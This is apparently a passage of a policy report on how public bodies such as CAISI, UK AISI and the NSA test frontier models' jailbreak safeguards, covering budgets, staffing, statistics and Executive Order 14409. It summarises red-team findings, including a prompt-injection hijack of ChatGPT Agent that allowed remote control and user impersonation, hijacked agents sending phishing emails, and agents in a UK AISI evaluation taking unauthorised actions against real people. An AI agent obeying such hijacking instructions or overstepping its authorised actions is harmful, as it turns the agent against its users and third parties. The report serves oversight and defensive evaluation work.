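However, the 0% in OpenAI's test applies to one attack. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for the same family of models in every round, so 700,000 hours of computing still left some for others to find. This doesn't prove that people are better than programs at finding jailbreaks, since UK AISI had inside information and often uses automated attacks itself.

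Automated testing also depends on an automated judge to decide which answers are harmful. OpenAI warns that results from another of its jailbreak tests vary more when the attacker gets many attempts, because the grader then has to be as robust as the model. Over thousands of attempts, even a rare grading mistake can look like a successful attack. An attacking program may also be much better at some attacks than at others. OpenAI says its attacking program, GPT-Red, is particularly strong at prompt injection, so a failure by GPT-Red to break a model would be weaker evidence that the model resists other kinds of jailbreak.

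### Illustration: how many testers an agency would need

As a hypothetical example, suppose a public agency wants to monitor 30 models, each model gets four substantial updates a year, and each updated version needs 1,000 hours of expert testing. The agency would need 30 × 4 × 1,000 = 120,000 hours of testing a year. If a full-time tester has 1,500 hours a year for this work, the agency would need 80 testers.

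The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Hours a year | Full-time testers |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 120,000 | 80 |
| 10 models | 40,000 | 27 |
| 60 models | 240,000 | 160 |
| 1 update a year | 30,000 | 20 |
| 12 updates a year | 360,000 | 240 |
| 100 hours per version | 12,000 | 8 |
| 3,000 hours per version | 360,000 | 240 |
| 1,200 working hours per tester | 120,000 | 100 |

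When several assumptions change at once, their effects multiply. The agency needs ten testers to cover 15 models with two updates a year and 500 hours of testing per version, but 480 testers to cover 60 models with monthly updates and 1,000 hours per version.

The number of hours per version is the hardest assumption to defend, because it depends on the test's purpose. If testers stop at the first universal jailbreak and need seven hours each time, testing the original 30 models takes 840 hours a year, a little over half of one person's time. A thousand hours per version would allow a broader search, across several fields of misuse and with tools and long conversations. That would still be less than the thousands of hours spent testing Fable 5 before its launch, and Amazon's researchers still found a narrow jailbreak in that model.

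UK AISI's resources give an idea of what is affordable. It has £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to the government's computing resources, which it values at over £1.5 billion. The New York Times puts its total government backing at £360 million, enough for about five and a half years at the current rate. Eighty safeguard testers would take up most of its technical staff, who also study capabilities, persuasion and the behaviour of AI agents. It studied just over 30 systems in its first two years, so testing 120 versions a year would require about eight times that pace.

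UK AISI might find it harder to recruit 80 testers than to pay them, since many of its current staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Its staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000, so 80 testers would cost at most £11.6 million a year in pay, about 18% of its budget. The same pay would use up CAISI's entire budget for this year, which is about $15 million.

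The calculation also leaves out computing and the cost of testing safely. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since had to strengthen the security of its test environment.

### Illustration: what a thousand failed attempts prove

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 independent attempts to jailbreak a model and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot rule out any rate below that bound with the same confidence.

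If the success rate is 3 in 1,000, an attacker who also makes 1,000 attempts can expect three successes and has a 95% chance of at least one. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the attacker still has a 63% chance of at least one success, but 37% of 1,000-attempt tests would find none. To lower the upper bound on the success rate to one in a million, the tester would need about three million attempts without a success.

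This model fits real attackers badly, mainly because they learn. An attacker who gets a partial answer will try something similar next, so the chance of success rises as the work goes on. UK AISI's seven-hour search presumably involved many failures before it produced a method that worked reliably, so the failure rate in the first six hours would have been a very poor predictor of the success rate in the eighth.

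A tester's own attempts are rarely independent either. A thousand rewordings of one idea may all fail for the same reason. If so, they provide little more evidence than a single attempt, and the bound of 3 in 1,000 is too optimistic. Attackers can also copy one another, so once somebody publishes a working method, everyone else's first attempt may succeed, as happened with the model that an expert broke in 10 minutes.

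Tests can also underestimate how much work an attacker would have to do. OpenAI can restrict or ban an account after repeated suspicious requests, while UK AISI's testers can keep going without this happening. A thousand attempts may therefore take an attacker much more work, depending on how easily they can open new accounts.

### What a public tester can do

An agency can learn a good deal by testing a sample of models, though it can't certify that a model has no jailbreaks. The obvious ones to test are the most capable models and any version whose safeguards have changed substantially. UK AISI has released an open-source tool, optstop, that continues an evaluation where the results are still uncertain and stops it where the estimates are precise enough. An agency can use the computing this saves to test more models.

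It can also put the same requests to several models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test of this kind, BioTIER, which mixes benign, dual-use and high-risk questions about biology. After Sol's limited release, SecureBio found that Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. Sol responded correctly to 99% of the safe prompts, so it rarely turned away legitimate users.

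OpenAI's own figures look better. Its biology monitoring caught 94.8% of the high-risk activity in examples that OpenAI had deliberately made difficult. SecureBio used different prompts and may draw the line in a different place, so both figures could be right. But officials who had only OpenAI's number would not know that Sol lagged behind other models on an outside test. A fixed set of prompts takes little work to run, and a poor score is informative because attackers are unlikely to do worse than the test did. A good score is less informative because it doesn't show what a determined expert could achieve.

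For that, the agency has to measure how much work an attack takes, as UK AISI does. It needs to report the hours along with the field of misuse, the testers' access, whether a public method was enough, and how much of its skill the model kept after the jailbreak. If the hours fall sharply after an update, the developer has probably weakened a safeguard. The testers may also have improved, since Davies says that attackers and defenders adapt to each other. Running the old attacks on the new version and the new attacks on the old one would help separate the two explanations.

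UK AISI cares about how much work it takes to break safeguards mainly because capabilities become cheaper to reproduce over time. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay a dangerous capability from becoming widely available, which gives defenders time to prepare. How much time they gain depends on the attacker. Seven hours of expert work would hardly slow down a state intelligence service, but a novice may never break the safeguards unless someone publishes the method.

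## The Commerce Department's testing centre

In the United States, testing a sample of models in this way would fall to CAISI. The centre has skilled testers and agreements with five large developers. But it is small, it can't make anyone cooperate, and it has had no permanent director since July 2026. Congress is considering a bill to double the centre's appropriation, which would pay for more tests but would not stop officials from withholding the results.

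### Money and staff

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. Transformer reports that the loan covers two years, so counting half of it brings CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million.

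Two published comparisons with Britain disagree because only one counts the loan. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. UK AISI's £66 million a year is worth between $80 million and $90 million, which is nearly six times CAISI's $15 million with the loan and between eight and nine times its $10 million without it. The $10 million is the better guide for planning beyond 2027, because the loan will have run out and CAISI will presumably have to repay it.

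CAISI probably has tens of employees. There is no exact public figure, but Transformer says UK AISI, which employs over 100 technical staff, has more than three times as many people as CAISI. Transformer describes CAISI's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions.

Hiring more people like him is difficult. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants an organisation that can recruit them for "tours of duty", or limited spells in government. This may be the only realistic way to get them, but it would suit some kinds of work better than others. Testers need time to learn how a developer's safeguards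 fit together, and those on short tours may leave soon afterwards, perhaps to work for that developer.

### Agreements with developers

The developers that work with CAISI include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have done so since the Biden administration, and the other three signed renegotiated agreements in May 2026. Edwards reports that the new agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release, including in classified environments. They also let it bring in specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce. For jailbreaks, the right to test after release is more valuable, because safeguard tests soon go out of date.

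By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It has published only a few, so outsiders can't tell how many tested safeguards. Most were probably capability tests, given that developers often supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed.

The centre's best-documented work on an American product is its July 2025 testing of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and uses websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's testers used early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version.

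CAISI's testers found two new security vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent. At first they thought neither was useful to an attacker, because OpenAI's other protections blocked the way. They then got past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, which uses prompt injection to take control of an agent. In certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where they had logged in. The complete attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

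This shows that CAISI's testers are skilled, since the attack required knowledge of both conventional hacking and machine learning. It's weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because the attacker would have been a third party turning the agent against its user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the one seeking forbidden help. The quick repair also doesn't show that jailbreaks can be fixed as quickly. Part of the attack relied on ordinary software flaws, and fixing one weakness can stop an attack that needs several. By comparison, Anthropic needed nearly three weeks for Fable 5's new classifier.

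UK AISI did work closer to jailbreak testing for OpenAI that summer, and sent it more than a dozen reports on the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

### Evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has published more about Chinese models than American ones. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. Chinese developers also often release their models' parameters, which lets CAISI test those models without asking anyone for access.

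The centre's best-known jailbreak figures come from a September 2025 NIST publication, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The centre compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models responded to 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

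These figures are out of date because DeepSeek has released newer models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the models itself and did not use DeepSeek's online service. That's the right test for a company that downloads the model, but it leaves out any extra filters on the service. Leaving them out probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because gpt-oss is an open-weight model too. The announcement also had an obvious political purpose. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

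CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, covered nine capability benchmarks in five fields but included no safeguard results (CAISI, 2026). Its main finding was that the model was about eight months behind American models, whereas DeepSeek's own figures showed it to be about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance and included some with unpublished questions, which makes it harder for a developer to raise its score by training on the test. An independent tester could check developers' claims about jailbreaks in the same way.

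The centre came closer to this in July, when it tested a model from another Chinese company. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) contains the fullest safeguard test the centre has published this year. The testers wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each a single message with a plainly malicious purpose. They tried these without a jailbreak, and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. They also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, since a jailbroken model may comply with a request but give no useful information.

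GLM-5.2 did fairly well, refusing most of the requests even with the jailbreak. The jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed. It did worse in biology, where it answered sensitive questions more often than the American models. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved developing an exploit over as many as 300 turns, without any malicious framing, it never refused. So the safeguards mostly stopped people who stated a malicious purpose, and an attacker who described only the technical work would not have needed a jailbreak.

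The test of single messages would have missed this. It is also weak evidence of what a determined expert could do, because the testers used only jailbreaks that were already public. Because the model is open-weight, CAISI calls the results a lower bound on how easily people can misuse it.

CAISI can also work quickly. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week later. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Almost all of the assessment is about capabilities. Its only finding on safeguards is that they did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

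### How much of this was safeguard testing

Safeguard tests are a small part of what CAISI has published, and most of them concern open-weight models. Jailbreaks matter least for these models, since attackers can remove their refusals without a jailbreak. The results, particularly those on hijacking, are still useful to a business that builds a product on a Chinese model and leaves its safeguards in place. They are much less informative about the closed American models, whose safeguards do the most to keep dangerous capabilities from the public. Those models appear in the reports mainly for comparison.

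CAISI has done some unpublished testing of American models' safeguards. According to Anthropic, for example, it tested both versions of Fable 5's safeguards. But Transformer points out that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several findings from UK AISI and none from CAISI. The centre may have reported flaws privately or worked on classified problems. If so, its contribution is larger than it looks, but neither the public nor a rival developer whose model has the same weakness can learn from it.

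Developers' own publications don't fill the gap for Chinese models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them, according to the Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No agency needs to test all the others, many of which must be obsolete by now, but CAISI's handful of reports covers very few even of the important ones.

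Lack of staff is only part of the reason. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in early 2025, "only for the results to languish internally". CAISI published its evaluation of R1 at the end of September. If the official is right, the testers finished within days and the delay of several months arose higher up.

### Authority and access

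CAISI cannot legally require a developer to hand over a model or fix anything. Transformer reports that nobody in the federal government is legally required to listen to CAISI either. Congress has never put the centre's responsibilities into law, so an administration can change them or close the centre without asking Congress.

CAISI's lack of power over developers may matter less for safeguard tests than it seems. For the GLM-5.2 comparison, it tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 through cloud services with the same safeguards that the public gets, which are roughly what an ordinary attacker would face. CAISI still needs a developer's cooperation to see a model before release and to get the kind of inside help that speeds up UK AISI's searches for new jailbreaks.

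There is no public sign that any of the five developers has refused CAISI access. But a developer could withdraw without breaking a law, and might do so if a test delayed an expensive launch. It could also keep cooperating but give CAISI less time or information, which would be much harder for outsiders to notice.

### Directors, reports and names

CAISI lost two directors in four months. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that the Commerce Department confirmed Fall was leaving but gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director while keeping that job. In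 November the centre still had no permanent director.

Officials also limited what CAISI could tell the public. In May they had it take down an announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Early in June, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told it to stop publishing model assessments while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. This account comes from unnamed people quoted in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Some saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over model testing. Others in the administration were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

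The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both appeared in July, so the halt was not total. Both models are Chinese, however, and the GLM-5.2 report has no section on Chinese propaganda, which the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation covered. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked why CAISI had stopped publishing such findings. Khanna also repeated reports that the White House had forced out Fall as well as Burns, which the Commerce Department has not confirmed. In November ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

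CAISI has good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of a working jailbreak would help attackers, and a developer may need time to respond before anyone mentions the flaw. But CAISI's published reports give success rates and describe the methods in general terms. It could publish similar reports on American models after a delay without helping attackers much.

The Biden administration set up the centre as the AI Safety Institute. Early in Trump's second term, Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as part of a change in its purpose. Its renaming as CAISSI in autumn 2026 seems to mean very little for its work. The Pentagon also renamed its own AI office. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the Marine Corps told its personnel that "Super Intelligence" covers the same technologies as the legal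 definition of AI.

### The move towards the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a CNA/Reuters story citing the technology news site The Information. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

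The suspension of Fable 5 is the best argument for the move, because CAISI's own tests seem to have had little influence on that decision. If the centre's senior staff had already been reporting to Cairncross, he might have seen a comparison with other public models before Lutnick sent his letter. Supporters also expect a link to the White House to make the centre more prominent and perhaps better funded.

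Keeping the centre in the Commerce Department wouldn't guarantee its independence. The department exists to promote economic growth, which Transformer reports could conflict with CAISI's focus on safety. Some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving the centre to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon for this reason. Lutnick's use of the DeepSeek evaluation to promote American products also suggests that politics was affecting the centre well before October.

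Critics fear that officials will change or hold back CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told the Associated Press she hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy for such powerful institutions. Their worry has some basis because Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing. If he also supervises its senior staff, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether CAISI found nothing wrong with a model or withheld what it found.

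Developers now show CAISI unreleased models and discuss weaknesses with it voluntarily. They might share less with testers who report directly to people who can recommend a recall, especially after what happened to Anthropic. AI analysts told the *Wall Street Journal* that companies could also change their release plans if they feared that national security officials would slow them down.

On balance, there is a stronger case for getting CAISI's advice to the White House than for putting its staff under White House officials. A written rule could require an assessment from CAISI before anyone restricts a model over a jailbreak, with a short deadline for emergencies. Such a rule would have helped in June and left the testers where they were. The White House may prefer the informal arrangement because it is quick, but a later administration could also undo it quickly.

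### H.R. 9363 and the $100 million estimate

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year for it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill, which has support from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, which appears to be its last reported progress. CAISI's allocation was still $10 million in November. If both chambers do not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passes, Congress would still have to provide the money, because an authorisation only permits the spending.

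The $20 million is twice CAISI's current appropriation but only a third more than it has this year, counting the loan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that under the bill CAISI could do something similar to what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

Obernolte himself thinks this is too little. At the hearing in July he told Kratsios that the centre would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year". Kratsios agreed that CAISI would benefit from more resources, though he didn't endorse a figure. Obernolte had offered an amendment for $100 million during the committee's work on the bill but withdrew it. According to FedScoop, he explained that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources say he withdrew it because House rules barred the committee from exceeding $20 million.

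Both reasons may be true. There is no public costing for the $100 million, and the right amount depends on what Congress wants CAISI to do. A small team can run fixed sets of prompts against the leading models, but searching for new jailbreaks after every update requires a large one. The same figure appears in the draft Great American AI Act, a broader bill that Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan. That bill would also move CAISI out of NIST and have it license outside auditors, but it has almost no chance of passing in this Congress because of disagreement over overriding state laws.

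### What more money would change

More money would most obviously pay for testers and computing. At British salaries, the 80 testers in the earlier example would take up about three-quarters of a $20 million budget but only 15% of a $100 million one. American salaries would probably be higher. CAISI also has to run large open-weight models on rented hardware, which a larger budget would cover. MeriTalk reports that in February 2026 NIST was looking for companies that could host the models.

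CAISI could also pay others to do more of the work. It already does some of this through a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, announced in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first result, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem. The government chose the subject, experts wrote the questions, and Scale ran about 30 frontier models on them. Even when models recognised that a question might have a dangerous use, they usually answered it. That's a useful finding about safeguards, and CAISI's small staff might not have been able to produce it alone. But the first benchmark came 20 months after the agreement was announced.

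H.R. 9363 would improve CAISI's budget more than its recruitment. Many of UK AISI's staff gave up far higher pay to work there, which suggests that good researchers will accept a government salary if they believe in the work. They may be less willing to join a centre whose last two directors left within months and whose reports may never be published. The legal status that the bill gives CAISI might help recruitment more than the additional $10 million. It would make the centre harder to close, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the White House from removing a director.

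A CAISI with $100 million could search for universal jailbreaks much as UK AISI does, and would probably find some. But the money would not oblige officials to publish results or consult CAISI before acting on a jailbreak, or oblige developers to report what they find. If a developer had already found a universal jailbreak in its own testing and told nobody (finding B), CAISI would have to discover it independently, which could take many hours.

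## The NSA and the voluntary review before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets the director of the NSA, rather than CAISI, decide which new models the government should examine before release. The review is voluntary, measures hacking ability and takes place before release, so it does little to find jailbreaks in models that people already use, although the NSA has skills and facilities that would help with that work.

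### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for working with developers. CISA helps protect civilian government networks.

The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also had to set a threshold, and the NSA's director decides which models pass it and therefore count as covered frontier models. According to the White House's published text, he consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon. The Commerce Department isn't on that list, although the agencies had to consult it, through NIST, when they designed the system. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its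 model scored.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. The government's access period ends when the model is released to the partners, which may be well before the public launch.

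Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. A developer can therefore withhold its model from the government until launch without violating the order. But the clause does not limit the powers officials have outside section 3. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Fable 5 off the market.

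Collin Hogue-Spears of the security firm Black Duck argues in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that the president could not have gone further without Congress, because existing national security laws offer no obvious basis for compelling a developer to submit a model. He may well be right about submission, but the Fable 5 episode shows that the government can impose serious consequences for a release without the power to demand the model first.

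Developers also have less choice about the label than about access. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), objects that the NSA decides with a benchmark "you can't see or contest". Developers' lack of choice is clearest for models already on sale, which the agency can test as a customer. It still needs the developer's help to judge an unreleased model.

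### The framework of August 2026

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to a White House official quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. White House staff went through it with companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that day that the administration had no plans to publish it, and it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Companies at the meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so they are essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Outsiders have to rely on what unnamed people have told reporters.

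Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) is the fullest of these accounts. It describes a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but reports that the framework doesn't clearly define either. In September a source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know when they were building such a model. That's odd, because the order asked for a threshold. The NSA may have a precise threshold that it hasn't shared, or the agencies may not have settled on one.

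During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access in detail. Officials encouraged companies to submit a version close to the one they planned to release.

The framework doesn't cover open-weight models or restrict what people do with them after release. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the White House told developers this on the same day that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, called for the world to adopt American open-source AI. There is a commercial argument for leaving these models out, since Chinese developers are releasing cheap and increasingly capable ones. But testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw or repair the copies afterwards.

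AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. Meta seems to have joined such reviews late. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June the White House was still publicly urging it to submit its models. Many companies with less advanced models will probably be left out of the reviews. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) cites critics who warn that the government may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

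A company can take part in the talks without submitting a model. On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". He named no companies and did not say whether any had given the agency an unreleased system. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that "access" could simply mean using a commercial service, and that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running.

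### Which agency does the testing

The order makes the NSA's director responsible for the designation but doesn't specify whose staff should run the tests. In May, Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that the NSA might handle classified testing. By August, sources were telling Axios that various officials, rather than a single office, would conduct the review. In September, Axios's sources still did not know who would review the models.

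CAISI may end up doing much of the practical work. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, and CAISI runs such evaluations under its agreements with developers. It would be sensible for CAISI to run the tests and the NSA to judge what the results mean for national security, but officials don't seem to have agreed on this. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* links the June halt in CAISI's reports to a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models.

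The administration has since added more bodies and voluntary commitments. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord mainly covers what the companies do themselves, so it doesn't settle who tests their models for the government.

In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the force will coordinate federal dealings with AI companies and answer directly to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to make recommendations and will also review how companies report breaches and hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super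 Intelligence Force’*. The arrangements under section 3 could therefore change again early in 2027.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government influenced a launch before the framework existed. Within two weeks of the action against Anthropic, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI first gave Sol a limited release, then released the models to the public in July. At the start of that month, the government was still negotiating voluntary release standards with AI companies, as Stan (2026) reports in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*.

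So the request could not have rested on the finished framework, which was still a month away. Officials didn't need the framework to get OpenAI to agree. OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its two most advanced models to export controls, which gave it good reason to accept even if nobody mentioned a penalty. It may also have agreed willingly, because a limited release gives a developer time to strengthen its safeguards while fewer people can attack them, and OpenAI was already strengthening its own with UK AISI.

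UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks up to the launch, so the delay did not produce a model that could withstand expert attack. The delay may still have been worthwhile if it gave OpenAI time to block the easiest jailbreaks, or defenders time to use the model on their own software. The government has not published any condition that OpenAI had to meet, so outsiders can't judge whether it met one.

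Lawyers had expected this kind of pressure. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warned after the order that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become standards that everyone is expected to meet. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, add that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners, though the order does not penalize them.

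The Next Web goes further and calls the combination of secret thresholds and a 30-day preview a "de facto gating mechanism". The GPT-5.6 case partly supports this view, because a request affected how a company released its product. But the public had the model within weeks, which suggests that any gate was fairly easy to pass. It is also only one case, decided before the framework was finished, so it can't show how officials will use the framework.

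### Why the review misses most jailbreaks

The NSA's benchmark tests a model's capabilities, so it provides little evidence about the model's safeguards. The result shows how much damage a jailbreak could do, which would help an agency decide which models' safeguards to test most often, but Section 3 does not direct any agency to do that testing. The section also covers only cyber capability, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model a covered frontier model.

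Officials could also use the 30 days to attack the safeguards. Section 3 doesn't forbid this, and a nearly finished model is likely to have nearly finished safeguards. UK AISI's experts have often needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak, so a month is long enough for a useful search. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that the review might reveal "potential abuse pathways" earlier. It also warns companies that they may face probing questions about their red-teaming results if they take part. A developer that had found a universal jailbreak before launch (finding B) might have to discuss it during the review.

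If the developer's testers found the same jailbreak a week after launch, section 3 would not require them to tell anyone. The Amazon finding came about two days after Fable 5's release, when a pre-release review would already have ended. Updates cause a similar problem, since a review of Sol before its July release would not have covered the version OpenAI put into ChatGPT in August.

When someone uses a jailbreak in a real attack (finding C), the order focuses on the attacker. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order does not require the developer to report how the attacker got past its safeguards, and the clearinghouse it creates handles software vulnerabilities, not jailbreaks.

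In October the NSA, NIST and CISA published guidance asking companies to voluntarily report "control incidents" to CAISI and the NSA. In these incidents, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action directed by an "adversarial source" counts as instructed. In a jailbreak, the attacker normally gives the instruction, so most jailbreaks fall outside the definition. The guidance addresses a different problem, but adding jailbreaks to the same reporting channel would take little redrafting.

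A public body can test the safeguards on a model already in use without the order. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal matters for Congress, covertly tested four popular chatbots. All four refused at first, but investigators eventually got a viable attack plan from each, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*. The NSA could run similar tests on any public model, if someone gave it the task and the staff.

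### What the NSA could contribute

The NSA has experience in breaking into and defending computer systems that few outside testers could match, so it can judge whether a model's exploit would work against a real target. It also has classified facilities where it can test a model against realistic military networks. According to *New York Times* reporting cited by Defense One, the agency already uses Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

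The NSA's AI Security Center is the obvious part of the agency to work on jailbreaks, but it has other duties. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the NSA, through the centre, to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI technologies. The Congressional Research Service says this could include joint testing and research. Most of this work would presumably protect AI systems from spies and hackers, rather than protect the public from misuse of those systems, which is the purpose of jailbreak monitoring.

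The same memorandum tells national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The NSA is therefore a customer of the companies whose models it judges. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute. An agency that wants a model for its own work might hurry the review or prefer that few others get the model. The risk that the NSA would keep jailbreaks secret for its own use is smaller, because it can ask developers for versions with fewer safeguards.

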